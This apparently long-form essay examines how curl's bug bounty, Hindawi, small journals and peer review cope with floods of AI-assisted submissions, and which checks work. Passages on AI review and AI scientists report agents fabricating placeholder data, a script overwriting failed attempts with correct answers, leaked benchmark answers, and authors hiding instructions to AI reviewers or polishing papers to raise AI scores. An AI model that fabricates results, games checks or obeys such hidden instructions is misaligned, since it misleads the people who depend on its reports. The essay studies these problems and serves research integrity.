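curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, so a security flaw in it could affect almost anyone who uses a phone or computer. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, describes working on it for more than 50 hours a week.

In April 2019 the curl project began a bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes. Researchers earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of about $1,150 each. An outside fund paid the rewards, so the project's own contribution was the time spent checking reports. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, says seven experienced maintainers were receiving three or four reports a week. Assessing each report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved several people.

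More than 15% of reports identified real vulnerabilities before 2025, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Assuming, for illustration, that each report takes the team eight hours, the work per real vulnerability rose from about 53 hours to at least 160.

Obvious AI fabrications explain only part of this. Cao reports that they made up about 20% of submissions in 2025, but even if none of those were valid, only about 6% of the rest were. Stenberg suspects that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, and that researchers had already found the easiest flaws in the programme's first five years. Reports didn't rise meaningfully at comparable programmes that paid bounties, such as those for Ruby and Node, so a bounty alone doesn't cause a surge. Stenberg couldn't explain why curl was affected more.

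Disclosure and punishment didn't help much either. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg added a form asking whether reporters had used AI. Three or four admitted it, then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Stenberg decided against an entry fee because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings would be kept out.

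The project stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026 and moved its security reports to GitHub, a site for hosting software projects. GitHub's tools didn't suit it, so it returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. The number of reports fell substantially while the project was on GitHub, then rose again, but the new reports were much better. By April, they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). In October, Stenberg (2026, *ignore the slop*) wrote that fabricated reports had practically disappeared since the spring, even though every report in recent months had involved AI.

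The effect of ending the bounty is hard to separate from the effect of better AI. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same rise in good AI-assisted reports. Those projects didn't all drop a bounty at the same time, so better tools probably explain most of the improvement. Ending the bounty probably helped keep the worst reports away, since a false report now earns nothing.

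The project's workload at least doubled as the reports improved, because good reports take longer to check than bad ones (Stenberg, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). At the 2025 rates, the team found a real vulnerability about every six weeks, compared with about one a week in April 2026. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that defenders were not yet widely using AI to sort vulnerability reports or fix the flaws.

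In October 2026, curl received about ten vulnerability reports a day over one weekend and the days that followed, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes the key maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit. From 26 October, the project asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. Attackers will get slightly longer to exploit those flaws before a fix ships. More than 90% of submissions in recent years would have fallen under the new policy.

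Accurate reports can create a lot of work. On 5 November, Anthropic's automated scanner, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Most of the reports were at least somewhat useful, but they described problems that no user had run into, and Stenberg said the project might reconsider taking part. They resemble marginal submissions to a journal, except that each one can require a repair.

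The curl project can't stop reading vulnerability reports. Stenberg considered dismissing all low-severity ones, but the international system that numbers known vulnerabilities allows appeals, so somebody else would register the flaws anyway. Some of the maintainers sell support contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases, and they feel responsible for their users. The bounty stopped being worthwhile, but the reporting channel is still very valuable to the public. Most of the companies that depend on curl pay nothing towards it.

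### Hindawi

Hindawi shows what can happen when a publisher keeps accepting papers after its checks have stopped working. *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, a highly critical history by jamesclaims on Substack, dates the start of the trouble to 2020. Dozens of guest editors, whom journals had invited to run special issues, accepted thousands of nonsensical articles. Wiley, a much larger publisher, completed its purchase of Hindawi in January 2021 for about $300 million. By this account, its staff noticed the problem in August 2022.

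Wiley then paused the special issues and lost $9 million in revenue, as Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023) reported. Hindawi retracted over 8,000 articles in 2023, more than all publishers combined had ever retracted in a year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Hindawi's total has since reached about 11,300.

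Wiley's revenue from Hindawi fell by $18 million in one quarter, and the company expected to lose $35–40 million over the financial year. Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023) reports that Wiley decided to drop the brand and fold the roughly 200 journals into its own list. Wiley kept most of the journals, so it presumably thought they were worth defending under a different name.

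Generative AI had little to do with this fraud, which began in 2020 and which Wiley noticed before ChatGPT existed. The difficulty of checking wasn't the main problem either, because an honest editor would have spotted within minutes that the articles were what one investigator called "meaningless gobbledegook". The publisher had handed the checking to guest editors, and the mills apparently got papers in through some of them. In the checking rule, *d*, the chance that a check catches a bad paper, was therefore close to zero at these special issues, however easy the check was.

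### How publishing fees reward acceptance

Open-access publishers have a financial reason to accept more papers. Vines assumed that a journal spends about $100 to reject a paper after review and $250 to accept one, before production. If the APC is $2,000, for example, accepting a doubtful paper instead of rejecting it leaves the journal $1,850 better off. A subscription journal making the same choice would be $150 worse off. So an APC journal that considers only its own finances will reject a doubtful paper only if it expects the paper to cost it more than $1,850 in reputation and clean-up.

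Hindawi gives a rough idea of the size of that cost. The expected loss of $35–40 million works out to about $3,100–3,500 for each of the 11,300 retracted papers. At $2,000 per paper, the fees would have totaled $22.6 million, so on these assumptions the papers lost Wiley money within a single year. But Wiley collected the fees first, and the losses followed only because people exposed the fraud. If each exposed paper costs $3,300, accepting fakes is profitable on average unless the chance of exposure is above about 60%. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted only 28.7% of suspected mill papers.

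A few retractions do a publisher very little harm, but thousands can get a journal dropped from the databases that universities rely on. Anna Abalkina told the research magazine Horizons that submissions to the Swiss publisher MDPI fell markedly after databases delisted several of its journals in 2023 and 2024. The threat of delisting gives publishers a stronger incentive to keep fraud below the level that would attract attention than to catch every fake. Abalkina thinks commercial publishers have little incentive to really fight paper mills.

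Publishers reply that they already reject many suspect papers. Frontiers told Horizons that its research integrity unit has 66 staff and rejects around 40,000 manuscripts a year, which is more than a quarter of the publisher's submissions and half of its rejections. If Frontiers would otherwise have published even a tenth of those papers at a $2,000 fee, the unit costs it $8 million a year in lost income on top of salaries. Springer Nature says it screens each manuscript several times before an editor sees it, and publishers now share information about suspicious submissions. According to jamesclaims in *The Hindawi Files. Part 3*, Springer Nature listed mass retractions like Wiley's as a material risk when it sold shares to the public.

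These efforts are substantial, and a publisher that cared only about this year's fees wouldn't make them. But a count of rejected papers doesn't show how many fakes got through, and publishers report the figures themselves. The fee probably has the most influence over borderline papers, where an editor could defend either decision and nobody outside the journal will check.

### Small journals

Small journals often have no APC income, which gives them less reason to accept bad papers but also leaves them no money for checking. Submissions to the smallest journals on ScholarOne's system grew by 81% in a year, and these journals have minimal administrative support, according to Dahl.

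Suppose a journal gets 40 submissions a year and its editor can give it 250 hours a year. If each submission takes three hours to handle, including finding reviewers, the editor now spends 120 hours a year on submissions. If submissions grow 81% a year, this rises to about 217 hours next year and 393 the year after. The true growth rate may be much lower, but even at 40% a year, the work would take up all 250 hours in a little over two years.

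A large publisher can spread the cost of an integrity officer over many papers. An officer paid $60,000 a year costs $10 per submission at a journal that receives 6,000 submissions a year, and $1,500 at one that receives 40. Frontiers has one integrity employee for roughly every 2,400 submissions. At that ratio, a journal with 40 would get about 30 hours of an employee's time a year. It could only buy that time through a shared service, because it amounts to about a sixtieth of a full-time job.

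Small journals have one advantage, since a paper in a journal outside Scopus is often worth little to a fraudster. But a small reward may now be enough to attract fraud, and people who generate papers in bulk may not look closely at where they send them, as the queue at *Law, Technology and Humans* suggests.

If such a journal's editors resign, few people outside the field will notice. The journal could stop taking unsolicited papers, move to invited ones or accept submissions with little review. The last does the most harm because the journal keeps its name while its approval becomes worthless, and it may never regain its credibility if good authors stay away.

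### Comparing gatekeepers

The table scores the four cases, along with elite journals and large funders, on the six features. "High" always means the feature makes the gatekeeper harder to defend. Scores marked E rest mainly on evidence, and those marked I rest mainly on inference.

| Gatekeeper | Value of passing | Verification cost | Difficulty of punishing | Difficulty of charging | Duty to consider everyone | Loss falls on others |
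|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarkesworld | Medium, E | Low, E | High, I | High, E | Low, E | Low, I |
| curl's bounty in 2025 | Medium, E | High, E | High, E | High, E | High, E | High, E |
| Hindawi, 2020–22 | High, I | Low, E | Medium, I | Medium, I | Low, E | Medium, E |
| Small journals | Low, I | High, E | High, I | High, I | Medium, I | High, I |
| Elite journals | High, E | High, E | Medium, I | Medium, I | Low, I | Medium, I |
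| Large funders | High, E | High, I | Low, I | High, I | High, I | Low, I |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a single feature can decide the outcome. Clarkesworld survived mainly because its checks are quick and it could close for a few weeks without harming anyone. Hindawi had two of Clarkesworld's advantages but failed because it let people with a stake in the result do the checking. The curl bounty scored high on everything except the size of the reward, and the maintainers removed the reward.

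Elite journals and funders offer the largest rewards, so they should attract determined fraud, but they can usually afford to defend themselves. Working for an elite journal also brings academics some prestige, which probably helps explain how *Organization Science* doubled its number of volunteer editors.

Funders can afford to check applications. The European Commission's 2026 fellowship budget is about €434 million for 21,627 applications, or roughly €20,000 each. Spending 1% of the budget on checking would provide about €200 per application, close to the value of one careful four-hour review. Funders also lose their own money when they make a mistake, and they know who their winners are. For gatekeepers like these, the likelier harm is slower, noisier selection and panels that rely more on applicants' reputations.

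Small journals are the largest group of institutions at stake in the table, and the evidence on them is the thinnest. The table leaves out how much their readers value them. A journal that serves one region or a narrow speciality may be the only one that will publish certain work, so its *v* could be high even though hardly anyone cites it. No dataset shows how many such journals have closed to outside submissions since 2023, or how many now accept papers that nobody has read closely.

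## Can verification become cheap?

A small journal with a growing queue would have more good options if software could do some of the checking that now takes experts' time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validation as the biggest question that AI research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Some checks already take almost no human effort, but others still need an expert or records that the submitter doesn't control.

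### What each check can settle

| Question | What software can do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited works exist? | Look up each reference in a database | Whether the works support the claims |
| Has an image appeared before? | Compare it with published images | Whether a new image shows a real sample |
| Is another journal considering the same paper? | Compare manuscripts, if publishers share them | Whether the research is sound |
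| Are the reported numbers possible? | Recalculate them | Whether anybody collected the data |
| Do the data and code produce the results? | Run the code | Where the data came from |
| Did the experiment take place? | Very little without outside records | Nearly everything |
| Does the result matter? | Compare it with earlier work | The judgement itself |

Some impossible numbers are easy to detect. If 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, their average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a paper that reports an average of 3.47 contains an error. This check takes a fraction of a second, and its arithmetic is always right. But it can't distinguish a typing mistake from an invented study, and an invented average of 3.48 would pass.

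*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) compares such checks by dividing the effort each one takes by how decisive its result is, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, a two-hour review that is only 5% decisive is equivalent to spending 40 hours on a mathematical proof that settles the matter. A very quick check can therefore still be a poor choice if its result does little to answer the editor's question.

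### Publishers' shared screening

Publishers increasingly pool their screening. The STM Integrity Hub, which a publishers' trade association launched in May 2022, combines 15 tools for finding suspect papers. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026), more than 35 publishers use it to screen about 125,000 papers and intercept about 1,000 suspected paper mill submissions each month.

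The hub's 1,000 suspects amount to one paper in 125. Whether that is a good result depends on how many of the papers came from mills. If 1% did, the hub catches at most 80% of them. If 5% did, it catches at most 16%, and if the share was the 10% or so that the BMJ classifier flagged among cancer papers, it catches at most 8%. The published numbers come from the industry and include no rate of misses or false alarms. The false alarm rate is at most about 0.8%, though, because that is the share of honest papers the hub would wrongly stop if all 1,000 suspects were honest.

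The hub could still save reviewers a lot of time. If all 1,000 papers would otherwise have gone to two reviewers who spent four hours each, it saves 8,000 reviewer hours a month. The actual saving is smaller, because editors would have desk-rejected some of the papers without the hub.

The hub screens about 1.5 million papers a year, roughly a tenth of the 15 million submissions that Vines estimated. Its members are a small share of the world's thousands of publishers, and the industry report behind these figures recommends extending it to smaller ones. Those publishers probably need it most, since they are unlikely to have research integrity teams the size of Springer Nature's, which has 55 people, or those at some larger companies, which have more than 100.

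### Reference checkers

Invented references should be the easiest problem to catch, because a program can look up every citation in seconds. Reviewers at ICLR 2026 evidently missed them in at least 50 of 300 submissions, according to a field report by Cao, who doesn't say whether the 300 were a random sample. If they were typical, more than 3,000 of the 19,490 papers under review had invented references. Checking every reference by hand would have taken about 26,000 hours across the conference, at two minutes per reference and 40 references per paper.

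Software makes it quick to check that references exist, but its mistakes add up across a reference list. Suppose a checker wrongly fails to find 1% of genuine references, perhaps because they are books, come from small journals, or contain a typing error. A third of honest papers with 40 references would get at least one false alarm. If the checker flags only papers with two or more missing references, the share falls to about 6%. At an error rate of 0.1% per reference, about 4% of honest papers would be flagged even if one missing reference were enough. These error rates are illustrative, and an editor would need the real ones before rejecting a paper based only on the software's result.

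An invented reference shows that nobody checked the reference list, but checking references can't establish whether the results are true or false. These checks are also likely to become less useful as submitters learn what journals look for. Bichler and Gopal note that weak manuscripts now arrive with citations that pass automated checks.

### Why finding AI text doesn't find fraud

The best AI-text detectors are accurate. Pangram, for example, wrongly flags fewer than one human text in 1,000. But detecting fraud requires knowing whether the work took place and who did it, which these tools don't measure.

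Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, 100 of them fabricated. AI wrote 60 of the fabricated papers and 360 of the 900 honest ones, whose authors wanted better English or a faster draft. A perfect detector of AI text flags 420 papers, of which 60, or 14%, are fabricated, compared with 10% of all submissions. A flag therefore barely raises the odds that a paper is fabricated. The detector also puts 360 honest authors under suspicion and clears the 40 fabricated papers written by human ghostwriters. Paper mills relied on human ghostwriters for more than a decade, and a detector would have passed all of that work.

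The flag becomes even less useful as more honest authors use AI. It would separate fraud from honest work only if fabricators used AI much more than everyone else, and by early 2026 more than half of submissions to *Organization Science* already showed some AI writing.

Detection is enough, however, when the rule is about how a text was written. Some 2026 reviewers for ICML, another large machine learning conference, agreed not to use a language model, and the conference distributed watermarked PDFs that allowed it to detect when they used one anyway. It flagged about 1% of all reviews as violations and desk-rejected 497 papers as a result, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026).

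### AI reviewers

Software that reads a paper and comments on it could in principle replace some of the time experts spend reviewing. Many reviewers already use it this way. Pangram, an AI-text detector, labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. If its usual false-positive rate held, only about 60 of those were written by humans. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models, so most of this probably broke no rule. Papers received almost four reviews each, so if the AI reviews were spread at random, about 60% of papers would have received at least one.

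The largest official trial of AI peer review took place at AAAI, an AI conference that received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five separate passes, with tools for running code and searching the web, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The AI reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI donated. At the $179 median that LeBlanc and colleagues found, one human review of each paper would have taken about $4.1 million worth of time.

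In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 on a scale from −2 to 2) on identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Just over half found the AI reviews useful and a fifth did not. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

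Biswas and colleagues also had a language model plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference, then measured how many the system found. They compared this with a baseline of a single request for a review.

| Type of planted flaw | Single request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
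| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

A system that finds three quarters of technical flaws for less than a dollar is a serious addition to peer review. But the test counts the flaws a review finds and not its false alarms, so a review that lists every conceivable complaint will score well. Respondents complained about length and nitpicking. The test also relied on a language model to judge whether each review had found the planted flaw. We can infer little from these results about detecting fabrication, because the system saw only the PDF and a well-made fake need not contain any of these flaws.

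Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that current AI systems should not produce reviews at all. They had a language model rewrite 60 ICLR papers without human oversight and found that AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average, although the science had not improved. Human reviewers' scores at the conference averaged 4.3. Authors can do this without breaking current rules, since conferences allow AI help with writing. Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which most conferences forbid. Ananya (2026) makes the same point for general readers in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

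AI scores were also less informative for editors. They correlated weakly with human scores (0.15) and were much higher, averaging 7.3 for one company's model and 6.1 for another's. Among 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review, Baumann and colleagues found that an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. The comparison somewhat favors human scores, since the conference used them to decide which papers to accept.

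The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Baumann and colleagues showed that AI review scores are easy to raise. The AAAI system gave no scores or recommendations, so authors had no number to raise, and a human had to decide whether each criticism was right. On this evidence, using AI reviews to list possible problems looks defensible, but using them to rank or reject papers does not. An expert still has to read the list, so it saves less time than the price suggests.

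### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer is useful because two people miss different things, but two copies of a language model tend to miss the same ones. In the test by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The effect was much smaller among AI reviews actually submitted at ICLR, perhaps because reviewers used different models and instructions.

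The loss is easy to calculate. If each reviewer's error has a variance of 1 and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* reviews has a variance of

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*

Averaging the scores of three independent reviewers cuts the variance to a third of a single reviewer's. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers cut it only to two thirds, and even a thousand leave it just above one half. Near that limit, another AI review adds almost nothing, even if it costs only a few cents.

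The problem is worse when authors use the same model as the journal. Suppose a draft has 16 errors and the model finds 12 of them. A sensible author runs the model first and fixes those 12. If the journal then runs the same model and it misses the same errors, it finds none of the remaining four and the paper passes. An independent check of equal quality would find three of them. In practice a model's answers vary from run to run, so the journal would find between zero and three on average. The paper has improved either way, but the journal learns little from its own check because the author has already fixed most of the errors it can detect.

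Using models from different companies to review papers helps if they miss different errors. Torres (2026) describes one experiment with this in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science. MoltJournal, a preprint server where AI agents submit and review papers, draws each review panel from different model families where possible.

### Reading the paper or running the code

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives the clearest evidence about which AI checks work, because the agents in this twelve-week study also founded a journal. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text. They flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but the referees treated it as if it were still hidden.

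With flag rates that close, a flag is almost no evidence that a draft is flawed. If half the drafts in a queue are flawed, a flagged one has a 52% chance of being flawed. Sixteen pairs is a small sample, but a second test supports the same conclusion. All 21 text-only judging set-ups that the researchers tried failed a basic test using papers with scrambled words.

Checks that read or ran the code did much better. When the referee panel stopped during an outage, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between code and claims in each. One script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew it. A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the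 deposited data. Running the scripts overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. The text-only referees were sometimes right, but nobody could tell when until someone tested their criticisms on the data.

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, and audits reproduced every claim they tested. The interpretations of those numbers were less reliable. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed.

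AI agents also produce a kind of fabrication that a reader of the paper can't see. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of research agents' honesty, describes a pattern in their logs in which an experiment fails to run and the agent generates placeholder data, then reports results as if the analysis had worked. The human author may never find out. Of the 135 papers by AI agents analysed in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), only 21 had passed an integrity audit. A single company's language model did the auditing, so the exact share is uncertain. The study also warns against treating a number as false just because a checker can't trace it.

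How an agent's records are organised affects how accurately they can be audited. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from each of three research agents, corrupted some, and had AI auditors look for the false ones in each agent's records. The auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records than with the other two agents' notebooks and working folders. DiscoveryAgent's developers ran this test and had an interest in the result, but tidy records are plausibly easier to audit.

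All of this applies to research done on a computer, where a folder can hold the complete experiment, but most submissions to most journals don't include such a folder.

### Formal proof

Decisive checks are easiest in mathematics. An author can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program then checks whether each step follows logically from the previous ones. The program rejects a fake proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it, without taking any of a referee's time.

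Writing a proof that a computer can check used to take far longer than writing one for human readers, so few mathematicians bothered. AI has reduced that effort too, so it can supply the evidence along with the claim. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

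A computer can check the logic of about 325 (45%) of the manuscripts that the model produced in bulk. The other 400 or so need a specialist to read them. At 20 hours each, that would take about 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four people, for the output of one model. A maths journal could sensibly require authors who rely heavily on AI to submit proof code, and return any manuscript that fails the checker.

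The program checks only the statement in the code. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the theorem in the paper, and Torres points to a gap of this kind in OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication. Reading one statement takes much less time than reading a proof, so the program still saves time, but this step is easy to skip. Torres also describes mathematicians organising a joint project to extract a readable argument from a verified proof that nobody yet understands. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its October release called it "the beginning, not the completion".

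Formal proof is also limited to checking the mathematics. Bichler and Gopal published Lean code that confirms selected steps of the algebra in their model of journals. The code cannot confirm that authors and editors behave as the model assumes, which is where most economists would challenge it.

Few other gatekeepers receive evidence as decisive. A vulnerability report comes closest, if it includes a script that reliably makes the program misbehave. Evidence from an experiment is less decisive because it concerns past events that the gatekeeper couldn't observe.

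### Asking submitters for evidence

If text no longer shows that work took place, gatekeepers could ask for evidence that does. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes that every submission consist of a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. Human reviewers read the brief but not the appendix, and decide whether the question is worthwhile, the approach convincing and the likely gains worth the effort. Models check the appendix by recomputing the statistics, re-running the code and querying the data again. Reviewers get the resulting checklist with the brief, and a paper has to pass both stages.

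This would save a lot of reviewing time. If three people each spent 20 minutes on each brief, 1,000 briefs would take 1,000 hours, compared with 8,400 for conventional review of as many submissions under the earlier assumptions. It would also direct human time to marginal submissions. The hundreds of formulaic papers on US health survey data would probably pass every check on the appendix, but a reviewer asked whether one more was worthwhile could reject it in minutes.

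One objection is that reviewers would reward an exciting pitch. Kostakos replies that a pitch without a sound appendix fails, and that re-running an analysis is a stronger test than a tired reviewer skimming the methods. That seems right for computational work, but it leaves humans to judge impact, which they agree on least. The NeurIPS committees disagreed about most of the best papers even after reading them in full, and a brief gives reviewers less to go on. Bichler and Gopal cite a pilot in which reviewers scored quality and impact separately and were more consistent on quality. Kostakos calls the proposal a provocation and leaves open how many reviewers each brief needs and who audits the models that do the checking.

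Fabricated data is a more serious gap. An invented dataset with working code passes every test in the appendix, because the statistics follow from the data and the code reproduces them. This matters less for computational research, where a gatekeeper can re-run the experiment. If the code and outputs have to survive a re-run, doing the study may be the easiest way for a fabricator to produce them. In hospital and laboratory research, inventing the records is still far easier than doing the study.

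Evidence from a third party helps there. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, told Times Higher Education that publishers are working with the makers of machines that produce Western blots, a common laboratory test for proteins, to help verify results. If an instrument attached a signed record to each image, a fabricator would need either the instrument and a sample or a way to bypass the signature. Cao makes the related argument that better AI output need not weaken a check on records of how the work was done.

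You and colleagues model how much such changes could matter. They define verification pressure as the claims arriving multiplied by the effective effort of checking each, divided by the effort available. Once pressure exceeds 1, reviewers can verify only a share *w* of claims, equal to 1 divided by the pressure, and they judge the rest by surface signs. If *n* is the ratio of the error in those signs to the real variation in quality, both measured as variances, the correlation between scores and true quality is

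1 / √(1 + (1 − *w*)²*n*)

A journal that receives 1,000 submissions, needs ten hours to check each one and has 2,000 reviewer hours has a pressure of 5 and verifies a fifth of its papers. If *n* is 4, the correlation is 0.53. Tools that cut the checking to two hours per paper would lower the pressure to 1, and every paper would get a decisive check. A fivefold rise in submissions would then bring the pressure back to 5.

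The model assumes that verification reveals the truth, which holds for a proof but not for a spreadsheet of invented patients. It does explain why You and colleagues want AI to check evidence and oppose training it to predict reviewers' scores, since a predicted score adds no checking. In the model, when reviewers verify little and polish takes little effort, authors gain more from improving a paper's appearance than its substance, and past a certain point it is rational for them to put no effort into substance. An early sign of this problem came in a 2024 trial, when NeurIPS offered authors an AI assistant that checked their answers to a list of good-practice questions. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could satisfy it with invented justifications.

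Requiring evidence also burdens honest authors. A clinical team may not be allowed to share patient records, and a historian has no code to run. Kostakos would let essayists put the whole essay in the appendix, which leaves the models little to verify. A journal that demands the same evidence from everyone would lose some good work in fields where the evidence is private or doesn't exist in digital form, but if it allows exceptions, fabricators will claim them.

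## Raising the price of an attempt

A gatekeeper that asks for evidence still has to check something for every submission, but it can reduce the number that arrive by making each one cost the submitter more. Under the break-even rule, an attempt is worth making when *pV* exceeds *c* + *qF*. AI has lowered one part of *c*, the cost of generation, but a gatekeeper can raise other parts by charging money, limiting how often people submit, requiring work in return or asking for proof of identity. These measures also burden honest authors, so they improve the queue only if they burden bad submitters more.

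### Submission fees

The fullest data on submission fees come from economics. In July 2026 Fourie had a web-search agent look up the fees of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers. Of these, 113 (22.6%) charged for submission, with a median fee of $143. Fees were much more common among higher-ranked journals, with 34 of the first 50 charging compared with one of the last 50. For 337 of the journals counted as free, the agent found no mention of a fee. A second automated search gave a different result for only five of 146 journals, so the overall picture is probably right.

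Few economics journals have started charging because of AI. Fourie matched 66 journals to a list from 2019 and found that 23 had raised an existing fee, one had lowered its fee, two had dropped theirs and only one had introduced a fee. Some management journals have moved faster. Lawford (2026) reports in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that *California Management Review* began charging in September 2026 because its limits on submissions hadn't held back the volume. Cunningham, as Gans summarises his argument, expects journals that can't easily judge quality to ration review by raising fees.

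The amount a submitter spends on fees per acceptance is the fee divided by the chance of acceptance. The table shows this amount for a $143 fee. The chances are illustrative, and the values of an acceptance are the rough ones used earlier.

| Submitter | Chance of acceptance | Fees per acceptance | Value of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone fabricator with a chatbot | 5% | $2,860 | $2,000 |
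| Paper mill without contacts at the journal | 5% | $2,860 | $3,000 |
| Paper mill with a cooperative editor | Nearly 100% | $143 | $3,000 |
| Student with a sound paper | 25% | $572 | $2,000 |

The fee stops the lone fabricator and takes nearly all the revenue of a mill that submits blindly. It takes only about 5% of the revenue of a mill that has an editor's help, and the mill could recover that by charging each of its five customers $29 more. So whether a fee deters a mill depends less on how wealthy its customers are than on how it gets papers into the journal. A fee would deter the cheap, careless submissions that AI has made possible, but would have little effect on the organised fraud that existed before.

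The fee is worth paying on average for the student, but a student who can't find $143 before the first attempt drops out, however good the paper is. Fourie points out that a fee selects the authors who value an attempt most, and they don't necessarily have the best papers. People who will lose a degree or a promotion without a publication value an attempt very highly, and they are the ones who buy from paper mills.

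Waivers protect poorer authors, and 88 of the journals in the census offered one to authors in low-income countries. INFORMS's *Submission Fee FAQ*, which covers the journal *Management Science*, describes a more generous waiver. Authors who can't pay select an option that requires no justification, and editors and reviewers never see who did. This removes most of the harm to students, but it also lets fabricators submit for free, since someone willing to invent data is unlikely to hesitate to claim a waiver falsely.

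When the fee is charged also matters. If a paper costs $15 to generate and an acceptance is worth $2,000, a fabricator breaks even at a 0.75% chance of acceptance. A $143 submission fee raises this to 7.9%. A $1,000 article processing charge, payable only on acceptance, raises it to 1.5%, because rejected papers incur no fee. INFORMS considered charging on publication but decided against it, partly because the journal might have waited years to recover its costs.

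Fees can also pay for checking. If 100 submissions need 140 reviewer reports, as Aczel and colleagues assume, a $143 fee per submission would provide about $102 per report. That is more than half the value of the time the median reviewer in LeBlanc and colleagues' study spent on a first review, which was $179. Only ten journals in Fourie's census reported paying referees in any form, and we can't tell from the census whether payment would bring in more reviews.

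### Delay and the next journal

Submitting to one journal delays submission to another, so Fourie measures the gain from an attempt against the value of sending the paper straight to the next journal down. If acceptance is worth $2,000 at the first journal and $1,500 at the second, and the second would certainly take the paper, the first offers only $500 more. With a 25% chance of acceptance at the first journal, trying it is worth $125, so an author facing a $143 fee would skip it.

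The paper then joins the second journal's queue. In Fourie's example with five tiers of journals, a manuscript generates 1.94 submissions on average if half of rejected authors try again, and five if all of them do. A fee reduces the profession's total reviewing work only if it makes authors give up, try fewer journals or choose journals that use fewer reports per paper. Otherwise it moves the work to other journals. If all the lower-ranked journals are free, a fee at the top probably sends many bad papers to the journals with the least time to check them.

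Waiting is part of the price too. In the simplest version of Fourie's model, the fee that makes the queue fit the supply of reviews, as a share of the gain from being accepted there instead of lower down, is

1 − *z* − *h*

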